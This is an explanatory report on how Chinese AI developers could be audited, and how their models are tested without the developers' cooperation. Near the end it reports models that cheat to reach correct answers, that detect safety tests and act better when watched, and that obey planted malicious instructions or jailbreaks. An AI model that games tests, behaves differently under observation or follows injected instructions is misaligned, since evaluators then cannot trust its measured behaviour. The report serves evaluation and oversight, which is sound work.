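The Chinese commerce ministry answered the next day that the rules are defensive and do not target any country, and that companies operating lawfully in China have nothing to worry about, according to HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑* (2026). The ministry also said, fairly, that China had drawn on other countries' laws. A French law of 1968 forbids people to hand over commercial or technical documents as evidence for foreign proceedings outside treaty channels, and an EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is a neutral source on how China will apply its new rules, so an auditor should ask the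 approving ministry in writing before the visit.

Most of the laws in the table allow disclosure with official approval, so a foreign authority can negotiate for that approval or over the rules themselves. In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed dropping a requirement that Chinese regulators lead on-site inspections of companies listed abroad. Four months later, it signed an agreement with American inspectors.

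### Inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies

The American inspectors came from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The board checks the work of any accounting firm that audits a company listed in the United States, wherever the firm is. For more than a decade, China refused to give it full access to firms in the mainland and Hong Kong, citing secrecy and sovereignty.

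Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two years. By the summer of 2022, the SEC had identified more than 150 Chinese companies at risk, and the first bans were less than two years away.

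The two sides signed their agreement on 26 August 2022 but described it differently. The PCAOB said that it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and that its staff would see complete working papers and could interview anyone involved. China's securities regulator said that the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. Both descriptions can be true, because inspectors can choose the files freely even if a Chinese official hands them over. But an accountant may speak less freely with that official listening.

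More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November 2022. They examined eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found serious deficiencies in all four of KPMG's and three of PwC's. A deficiency of this kind means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, not that the company's accounts were false. In a separate case in 2023, the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because large numbers of staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

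The inspectors saw the auditors' papers but not the companies' offices or computers. They could view some items, such as personal information, but not copy them. Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, avoided inspection altogether by leaving the New York Stock Exchange, a move they announced two weeks before the agreement. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of staying listed, but many observers suspected that the Chinese government did not want Americans reading the companies' audit files.

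The PCAOB decided in December 2022 that it had complete access, and it continued to inspect in 2023 and 2024. If China obstructs inspections again, the PCAOB can reverse that decision, which would restart the count of years towards a trading ban. Alibaba and many other Chinese companies still trade in New York, so the threat of a ban remains useful to Washington.

### Checking what happened to exported goods

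An end-use check is a visit to confirm that an exported product is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as promised. An American official might visit a Shenzhen laboratory to see a licensed measuring instrument, read its serial number and ask the staff what they do with it. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges these visits and its officials attend. By the autumn of 2022, the ministry had allowed none for more than two years, partly because of the pandemic.

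Under a policy introduced in October 2022, the US Commerce Department starts to put a company on its Unverified List if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days after it is requested. Listing makes exports to the company slower and more difficult. After another 60 days without a check, the department starts to move the company to the Entity List, which is much stricter. The policy penalises the company for its government's behaviour, which may be unfair but gives the company a reason to lobby its own officials.

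China began to allow checks within weeks. On 7 October the department added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, and in mid-December it took 25 off the list after successful checks. It removed another 27 in August 2023, shortly before the US commerce secretary visited Beijing. The Russian government did not cooperate, and under the same policy the department moved nine companies in Russia to the Entity List.

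Outsiders know little about what the inspectors found, because the Commerce Department publishes the list but not its reports on individual visits. A company's removal from the list shows that officials were satisfied about its identity and its use of the goods. Chinese officials know about each visit in advance, which gives a dishonest buyer time to bring back an instrument it had moved elsewhere. An inspector checking on AI chips can also count the chips in a rack but cannot tell by looking who is using them over the internet.

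The policy depends on having licensed American goods to inspect, so an American export official has nothing to check at a developer that trains on Chinese chips. The policy may therefore be becoming less effective for AI chips. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

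### Huawei's code in Banbury

Inspectors in Britain had closer access to the product itself. British telephone companies began buying equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, in the mid-2000s, and officials worried that the equipment could give China a way into the network. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where security-cleared British staff examined its source code and hardware. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff. It accepted the arrangement because it wanted to keep selling to British operators.

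A parliamentary committee complained in 2013 that Huawei was, in effect, checking itself. The government then set up an oversight board, which was chaired by a senior official from its signals intelligence agency and published annual reports. The accounting firm Ernst & Young tested each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

Its 2019 report described poor engineering. In one product, the centre found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, some with known flaws. This made it hard for Huawei to be sure it had fixed a flaw everywhere. The board could give only limited assurance that officials could manage the risk to British networks. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

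The centre also struggled to prove that the code it read was the code running in the network. Huawei's build process, which turns source code into machine instructions, was so irregular that the centre could not repeat it and get the same result. Later reports recorded some progress. The staff in Banbury could not properly examine how Huawei developed its products in China, or what anyone in the Chinese government had asked of the company.

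In July 2020 Britain told its telecom operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It did so because of American export controls, not because inspectors in Banbury had found something. The controls would force Huawei to change its chips and suppliers, and British officials thought they could no longer vouch for the resulting equipment. Other developers have probably noticed that Huawei lost the market even though it had opened its source code to inspectors for ten years.

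### Microsoft, G42 and chips for the Gulf

The most recent case directly involves an AI developer. When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding assurance agreement they had developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to security rules for the American technology it would receive, and press reports described it removing Huawei equipment and selling its Chinese investments. Reuters reported that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke the agreement.

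G42 accepted these conditions because it wanted American chips and Microsoft's cloud. The US government later applied the same approach more widely. Under a 2024 Commerce Department programme, foreign data centres can receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they meet conditions that include regular reports and on-site reviews by American officials. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to import the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

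The companies have not published the full assurance agreement, and neither they nor the two governments routinely publish inspection results. Outsiders therefore know that inspectors may visit, but not how often they do or what they find. The conditions are also meant only to stop American chips and models from reaching China or other unwelcome users. They do not require G42 to explain how it trained its Jais models or what its chairman, the national security adviser, has asked it to do.

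AsiaOne reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. G42 and Humain may now have to show American officials more of their customer records. That would also better prepare them for an audit of their own training runs, because the system that records customers' use normally records those runs too.

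### What an AI audit would examine

None of these inspections covered the development of a model, but together they suggest that inspectors would need to choose samples freely, interview the people who did the work, and get proof that the product they examined is the one on sale. An AI audit would apply these requirements to about six kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What an auditor could establish | What to compare it with |
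|---|---|---|
| Training data records | Where the data came from, and whether they include another company's model answers | Files in storage; the declared number of training tokens |
| Computing logs | How much computing each run used, and whether there were undeclared runs | Electricity bills, chip purchases, rental invoices |
| Internal test results | Which dangerous abilities the developer found, and when | A repeat of some tests on the same version of the model |
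| Incident logs | Misuse, break-ins, and behaviour that the developer did not expect | Customer complaints and support messages |
| Security controls | Who can copy the weights or change the safeguards | A live demonstration with an account that should not have access |
| Staff interviews | Who decided to release the model, and over what objections | Separate accounts from colleagues |

The auditor should first confirm which model the records describe. If the published weights have the same digital fingerprint as a file in the developer's training storage, the auditor can trace that file back through the developer's logs. For a closed model, the auditor must watch the developer calculate the fingerprint on the servers that customers use, then repeat the check later without warning. These checks avoid the problem that held up the staff in Banbury.

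Inspectors can use computing logs to check a developer's declared figures fairly exactly. Suppose those figures imply a training run of 7.2 × 10^24 operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, the run needs 1.8 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 5 million chip-hours. But the log shows 10,000 chips in use for 50 days, which is 12 million chip-hours. The developer should be able to explain the other 7 million. They could have an ordinary explanation, such as failed runs, experiments or later training, each of which would have left its own records, or they could have gone to a second large model that the developer did not declare.

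A developer could edit its own log, which is why the table has a third column. To hide 7 million chip-hours, it would also have to change the electricity bill and the rental invoices, which come from other companies. This safeguard is imperfect in China, where the electricity company is state-owned, but more people would still have to take part in the deception.

The auditor needs to choose incident log entries at random. If the developer has altered 2 percent of the entries, a random sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered entry (1 − 0.98^150). If it has altered only one in 500, the chance falls to 26 percent. Neither figure holds if the developer picks the sample. Sampling the log also cannot reveal deleted entries, so the auditor should also start from customer complaints and look for the matching entries.

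An engineer who truthfully answered an auditor's questions about the state could be committing an offence under the secrecy rule in China's intelligence law. It would be wrong to put a junior employee in that position, and silence would prove nothing. An auditor can instead review the history of changes to the model's refusals and instructions and ask who approved each one. Most changes in a Chinese chatbot will follow published content rules. The auditor should report any important change with no named author or reason, without guessing who ordered it.

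### Who inspects, where, and what the public sees

A foreign regulator can act on what it finds, but it faces the strongest legal barriers. A private firm gets in more easily, but the developer usually pays it. Well-known firms can also do poor work, even on financial audits, where the standards are old and detailed, as the PCAOB found at KPMG and PwC. A Chinese government institute could see secrets that no foreigner could, but Western readers would doubt its independence when another part of the same government had invested in the developer.

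A multinational team may be the most practical choice. A Singaporean institute, for instance, could lead a team with Chinese and European members, each of whom could attach a dissenting note to the report. The developer would pay a fixed fee into an escrow account in advance, so that it could not withhold payment over an unwelcome finding.

The team could work in the developer's offices, in a data room in Hong Kong or at a site in the customer's country. Hong Kong suited the accountants because they could work on mainland papers there once Chinese regulators had approved it. Moving logs out of the mainland would still need approval, and letting a foreign official read them on a screen in Beijing might too, because Article 36 restricts providing data, not only sending them abroad. Computing logs and security controls are best examined on site, where the auditor can see the machines, while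 test results and incident summaries are easier to send elsewhere.

A developer may reasonably redact users' names, passwords and the exact prompts that made a model give dangerous instructions. It should not redact dates, totals or the names of the models involved, because the auditor needs those to compare records. Every redaction needs a written reason, and one person whom both sides trust should see the original. The PCAOB's practice of letting inspectors read some items without copying them would work well for source code.

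The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds in individual audits without naming the audited companies. It keeps criticisms of a firm's general quality controls private for a year, then publishes them if the firm has not fixed the problems. An AI auditor could do the same with security weaknesses, which would be dangerous to publish before the developer had repaired them. The auditor should publish the scope of the audit from the first day, including whatever the developer refused to show.

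Auditors should watch for signs that a developer is staging or narrowing an inspection:

- The developer picks the samples, or replaces one after the auditor has chosen it.
- Important documents have creation dates from after the auditor announced the visit.
- Managers or officials attend every interview, or several engineers give the same answer in nearly the same words.
- The auditor gets policies and slides but no raw logs.
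- The machine needed to repeat a test is always unavailable.
- Redactions become heavier after the first awkward question.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. American companies also send lawyers to interviews, and a small developer may write its first proper safety policy because an auditor is coming. The auditor should write down what happened, ask once more for the missing item, set a deadline for it, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A slide show can support a finding that the developer keeps incident logs, but not that it investigates its incidents. The auditor should make some choices, such as which engineers to interview, on the morning of the visit.

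### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between China and the United States could one day provide the official consent that an audit needs. So far they have produced a plan for communicating about incidents. The first dialogue on AI took place in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to a commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent led the American side, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News.

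At the end of the month, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the key passages from each side, which are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing wrote AI. The governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but neither passage mentions inspection, access to records or any duty on developers.

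The incident channel is also vague. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could use the channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate. The published wording would not oblige Washington to hand over the agents' logs, or Beijing to do so if the roles were reversed.

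Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could help auditors later, because American and Chinese laboratories that use the same test can compare results. But a government can share its testing methods without revealing how a particular model performed.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a different agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem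 Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump spoke in favour of at least minimal safeguards but told reporters that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news organisation Caixin, still described it as upcoming. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had happened. Officials might count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) had described a dialogue planned for that city. An assessor should record the exchange as scheduled but unconfirmed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

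Abiri proposes that the next subject be what developers must do before they release a system. This would help auditors more than another statement on risks, because an inspector needs an agreed duty to inspect against. It would not automatically help Europeans, because an agreement between Washington and Beijing would give the AI Office no right to attend an inspection. China's foreign ministry also says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

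### Would a threat of exclusion work on an AI developer?

Three of the four cases support the view that a credible threat of exclusion produces access. China resisted PCAOB inspections for more than a decade, then signed an agreement within two years of a law that set a date for trading bans. It resumed end-use checks within weeks of a 60-day deadline. G42 accepted American conditions when it could otherwise have lost its supply of chips. Polite requests had achieved much less, at least with China.

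In each of these cases, the other side wanted something the United States controlled and could get or keep it by cooperating. A company on the Unverified List knew that a successful check would probably take it off. Zhipu has no such clear incentive, because it is already on the Entity List and there is no set inspection that would get it removed. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek plans to list in Shanghai, so an American trading ban would not affect either company. The EU could threaten to restrict their services, but Europe appears to provide too little of their income for that to matter much.

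The opposing argument is that governments gave way because the material was not very sensitive. An auditor's working papers describe sales and debts, and an end-use check concerns a machine that the United States had exported. A developer's training records could reveal methods that took years to work out, which data it used without permission and which ministries it serves. The departure of five state-owned companies from New York supports this argument, since their government may have preferred exclusion to letting inspectors see files that were sensitive enough.

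Huawei let British intelligence officials oversee the examination of its source code for a decade, although source code is among the most valuable things a technology company owns. It could do so because the code stayed in a building that Huawei paid for and the staff could not take copies home. This is the best evidence against the objection that inspection would expose a developer's secrets. Open-weight developers have already released their weights, often the most expensive thing to produce, so part of what an inspector would see is no longer secret. The objection remains strong for training data and for any record of dealings with the state.

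In return, Beijing could reasonably ask to send Chinese inspectors to American laboratories, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI or the US government agreeing to that. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. An inspection agreement would face many of the same difficulties.

A threat of exclusion will probably work only on developers that want foreign customers, and only for a limited list of records. A European bank choosing between two Chinese models could ask both developers for an independent check of their security controls and computing logs, and buy from the one that agrees. The threat is small, but the bank can carry it out without a new law, and the developer can comply without revealing its training methods.

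## Testing a model without the developer's cooperation

If neither developer agrees to the bank's request, the bank can still test both models itself or pay someone to do it. A tester with the published weights controls almost every test condition, but one with only an account on the developer's service leaves several conditions to the developer and has to draw narrower conclusions.

### Testing downloaded weights

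CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the model Zhipu released in June 2026, is a good guide to the method. CAISI, the American testing centre, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but it published the evaluations described here under its old name.

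The tester first identifies the exact version of the model, such as GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.4. A developer can replace a model's files without changing its name, so a report should also give the download date and each file's digital fingerprint. It should state the numerical precision too, because developers often publish weights that use 16 bits per number but serve customers a compressed version that uses 8. The compressed version needs half the memory and may perform slightly worse.

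The downloaded weights may differ from the model that the developer serves. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because a listing on OpenRouter suggested that Zhipu served that version, so the match is likely but unproven. CAISI also reproduced Zhipu's published scores on two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which suggests that it had set up its copy correctly. But two versions of a model can get the same science score and still refuse different requests.

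A tester who needs more certainty can send a few hundred identical prompts to both the downloaded copy and the developer's service. Model output is partly random, so identical weights can produce different text, and the tester should compare how often each kind of answer appears. If the two sets differ clearly, the service may be using other weights, hidden instructions or a filter. CAISI did not query Zhipu's service, and it warned that results there could differ, especially on safeguards.

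The tester then chooses reference models, because a score of 39 percent is hard to interpret alone. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A useful set includes the best closed models, at least one other open-weight model, and some older models, so the tester can estimate how many months the new model is behind the best ones.

All the models being compared should run under the same conditions. In many of CAISI's tests, the model works as an agent, using a program that lets it run commands and read the results. CAISI used the same kind of program for every model and usually set a budget of 500,000 or 1 million "weighted tokens". Text the model writes counts in full, unique input counts at 23 percent, and total input counts at 2 percent. A model that writes 600,000 tokens and reads 8.5 million, of which 1 million are unique,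 uses up the larger budget.

Equal treatment sometimes requires different settings. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Zhipu recommends, so CAISI used the prompt. When measuring capability, it also ran the American models without their developers' usual filters. It turned those filters on to test refusals, but ran GLM-5.2 without any, as a company hosting its own copy might. That comparison suits such a company, but it is a poor way to judge how careful Zhipu and OpenAI are, because Zhipu may filter requests on its own service.

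Finally, the tester reports uncertainty. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 percent of 285 difficult security puzzles, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The formula is:

**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

Here p is the share solved and n is the number of puzzles, so the standard error is √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285), or 0.029. Two standard errors either side of the score give a range of about 34 to 45 percent. Opus 4.8 scored 48.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.0 points. The gap of 9.1 points has a standard error of about 4.2 (the square root of 2.9² + 3.0²), so it is probably real. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.5-point difference is too small to rank the two models.

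### When the tester has only an account

A tester cannot keep the version of a closed model such as Alibaba's Qwen 4 constant. As one precaution, the tester can ask the same 200 control questions at the start and end of the test. If the share of correct answers falls from 80 to 70 percent, the developer has probably changed the model, its hidden instructions or its filters. A fall to 77 percent would be hard to distinguish from chance, so this check can detect only large changes.

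The developer could also train its next model on the tester's questions, or recognise a government tester's account and give it more cautious answers. Testers can reduce these risks by holding back their most valuable questions and using ordinary customer accounts. They should check the terms of service first, since some developers forbid this kind of testing.

Filters make a model's capability hard to measure. CAISI was able to test American closed models with the outer filters off, presumably because their developers arranged it. Without the same help from Alibaba, a tester who gets no answer from Qwen 4 may not know whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer.

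*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much narrower testing can be before a model's weights are released. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and their overall cyber score for it came from a single benchmark, so the score had a wider error range than other models' scores. Zhipu also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone who tests a model during such a delay should repeat the tests on the released weights.

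A test of a service can show only what the developer offered to the tester's account on the dates of the test. The test report should give those dates, the country the tester connected from and any version number the service displayed.

### What the American and British institutes found

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. The British institute, AISI, followed in July 2026 with its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The table lists both studies and the joint one on Kimi K3.

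| Evaluator and date | Model tested | Compared with | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks | Best US model ahead on almost all |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek models | 8 capability benchmarks | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months behind |
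| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 capability benchmarks | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Earlier closed models | 70 short cyber tasks; simulated networks | 4 to 7 months behind |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, GLM-5.2 | One cyber benchmark; one simulated network | Ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind US leaders |

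The largest differences in the 2025 study concerned security. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI also found that R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Not all Chinese models still have these weaknesses. In July 2026 CAISI could not hijack GLM-5.2 with any of 31 publicly known attacks. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against an automated search for new attacks, though not as long as the closed American models.

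To turn many scores into one number, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability into points, with every additional 400 points multiplying the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI found V4 Pro's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

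A model's performance may vary widely between tasks, which a single overall score does not show, so a buyer who wants the model for one purpose should look at the separate scores. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1 percent on one mathematics benchmark, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8 percent, but it scored 40.0 percent on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, against GPT-5's 73.5 percent.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. It scored 90 percent on the public GPQA-Diamond questions, compared with 91 for Opus 4.6. But it scored 44 percent to Opus 4.6's 60 on CAISI's unpublished programming test, and 46 to 63 on a largely private reasoning test. DeepSeek may have reported favourable benchmarks, or its model may have seen some public questions in training. Differences are also harder to detect on public tests where every model scores above 90 percent.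 CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it did not choose them based on the results.

AISI tested only cyber ability. Its 70 short tasks range from ones a data analyst could attempt to ones that need ten years of security experience, though only eight are at the top level. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

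AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, while V4 Pro did worse than another model seven months older than itself. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of up to 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so someone on a fixed budget could run V4 Pro many more times.

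UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, AISI cannot tell whether the model lacks hacking skill or cannot follow a long plan. AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities or assuming that the gap will stay the same. For open-weight models from January to September 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

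CAISI's figure of eight months is compatible with AISI's of four to seven, because CAISI's was for V4 Pro across five fields. Both institutes found GLM-5.2's cyber ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, the only question on which their results can be compared directly.

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of security flaws in browser software, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, with an error of 0.9. Neither assessment explains the difference between GLM-5.2's two scores. The institutes may have changed how they ran the benchmark, which is a good reason not to rely on small gaps between scores from separate reports.

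### What a clean result proves

In ExploitBench's 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, full control of the target program. The leading American models did so in 20 on average. Zero successes do not prove that the true rate is zero, and the same applies when a tester finds no safety failures. If each trial has a chance p of producing the outcome, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence:

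**highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n**

| Independent trials with no failure | Highest true failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 41 | 7.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail about once in every 100. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, about one tester in 20 would see no failures in 300 trials by chance. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 similar requests a month would have about 1,000 failures.

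The formula assumes that the trials are independent. CAISI's set of malicious cyber requests contains 30 questions. Asking each one ten times produces 300 answers, but the tester learns mostly about those 30 questions, and the result for other requests is closer to the first row of the table. ExploitBench's tasks all involve the same browser component, so even 7 percent may be too low a limit for Kimi K3 on other software. Attackers also keep looking for wording that works rather than choosing requests at random.

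Small samples also make successes hard to interpret. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 0.3 and 45 percent. The best closed model succeeded in seven of ten, which is compatible with a rate between 35 and 93 percent. The closed model is probably better, but these runs are too few to show that it is seven times better.

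### Why weak testing makes a model look less capable

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester did not bring it out. Bringing it out, which researchers call elicitation, includes finding the right prompt, giving the model suitable tools and allowing it enough time. If a model solves a task on 20 percent of attempts, a tester who allows only one will usually record a failure. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 67 percent (1 − 0.8^5), and a determined attacker can make many more.

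A tester can also mistake a refusal for an inability. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, but the refusals disappeared after a few repeat attempts. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly understate their best performance. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, although people who hold the weights can remove them. CAISI's figures are therefore a lower bound on what someone could get out of the model. A report on a test like this should say that the model can do "at least" what the test showed, and describe how hard the tester tried.

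Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by cheating when the security company Irregular tested it. Memorised code can also raise a score without showing that the model could solve a new problem. Testers should read a sample of successful attempts and keep some questions unpublished.

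A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would with a real user. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research company Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that one scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) adds that Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness a few months earlier and were now close to American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that ordinary evaluations may miss some ways in which Chinese models behave differently. Chow's account suggests that the same concern applies to American models. If a model's weights are open, testers can at least read its full reasoning for signs that it suspects a test.

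### What outside tests can and cannot show

| Subject | What an outside tester can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model can do with certain tools and a certain budget | What better preparation would bring out |
| Refusals | Which requests it declines, and in which languages | Whether the developer's own service adds filters |
| Political slant | How often its answers match a government's claims | Whether anyone ordered the slant |
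| Resistance to misuse | How often known attacks succeed | How it would respond to new attacks |
| Training data | Hints, such as passages it has memorised | The full list of sources, and whether the developer had permission |
| Unreleased models | Nothing | Whether they exist and what they can do |
| Internal use | Nothing | What work the developer gives its own models |
| The developer's security | Almost nothing | Who can copy or change unreleased weights |
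| Incidents | Only those visible from outside | Break-ins and misuse recorded in private logs |
| Who gives orders | Nothing directly | Instructions from owners or officials |

Filling in most of the right-hand column would take an on-site audit.

A model's political slant can depend on the language of the question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. A European company with customers who write in Chinese will miss much of this slant if it tests the model only in English. The slant could have several causes, including China's published content rules, the Chinese texts in the training data and a direct instruction to the developer.

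Tests can raise suspicions about training data, but rarely confirm or rule them out. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Zhipu might have trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu did not respond to Axios. Similar answers are weak evidence of deliberate copying, because a model can pick up another's phrasing from the web. DeepSeek has given this explanation for its V3 model, acknowledging that some of the web pages it crawled contained many answers from OpenAI models, but denying that it intentionally added OpenAI's synthetic data in the last phase of pre-training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds DeepSeek's disclosure incomplete, and testing V3 would not supply the missing information.

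### Are government testers neutral?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on the Entity List. When CAISI published its 2025 study of DeepSeek, Secretary Howard Lutnick called the Chinese models "adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* connects the study to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for evaluations of Chinese models. DeepSeek could reasonably question whether CAISI would have published a result that embarrassed Lutnick.

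Critics can also question how CAISI chose and presented its measurements. It announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models. The underlying rates were less dramatic, at least for V3.1, which Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, puts at 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. A test made up only of Chinese government claims also cannot detect any slant towards the US government's claims.

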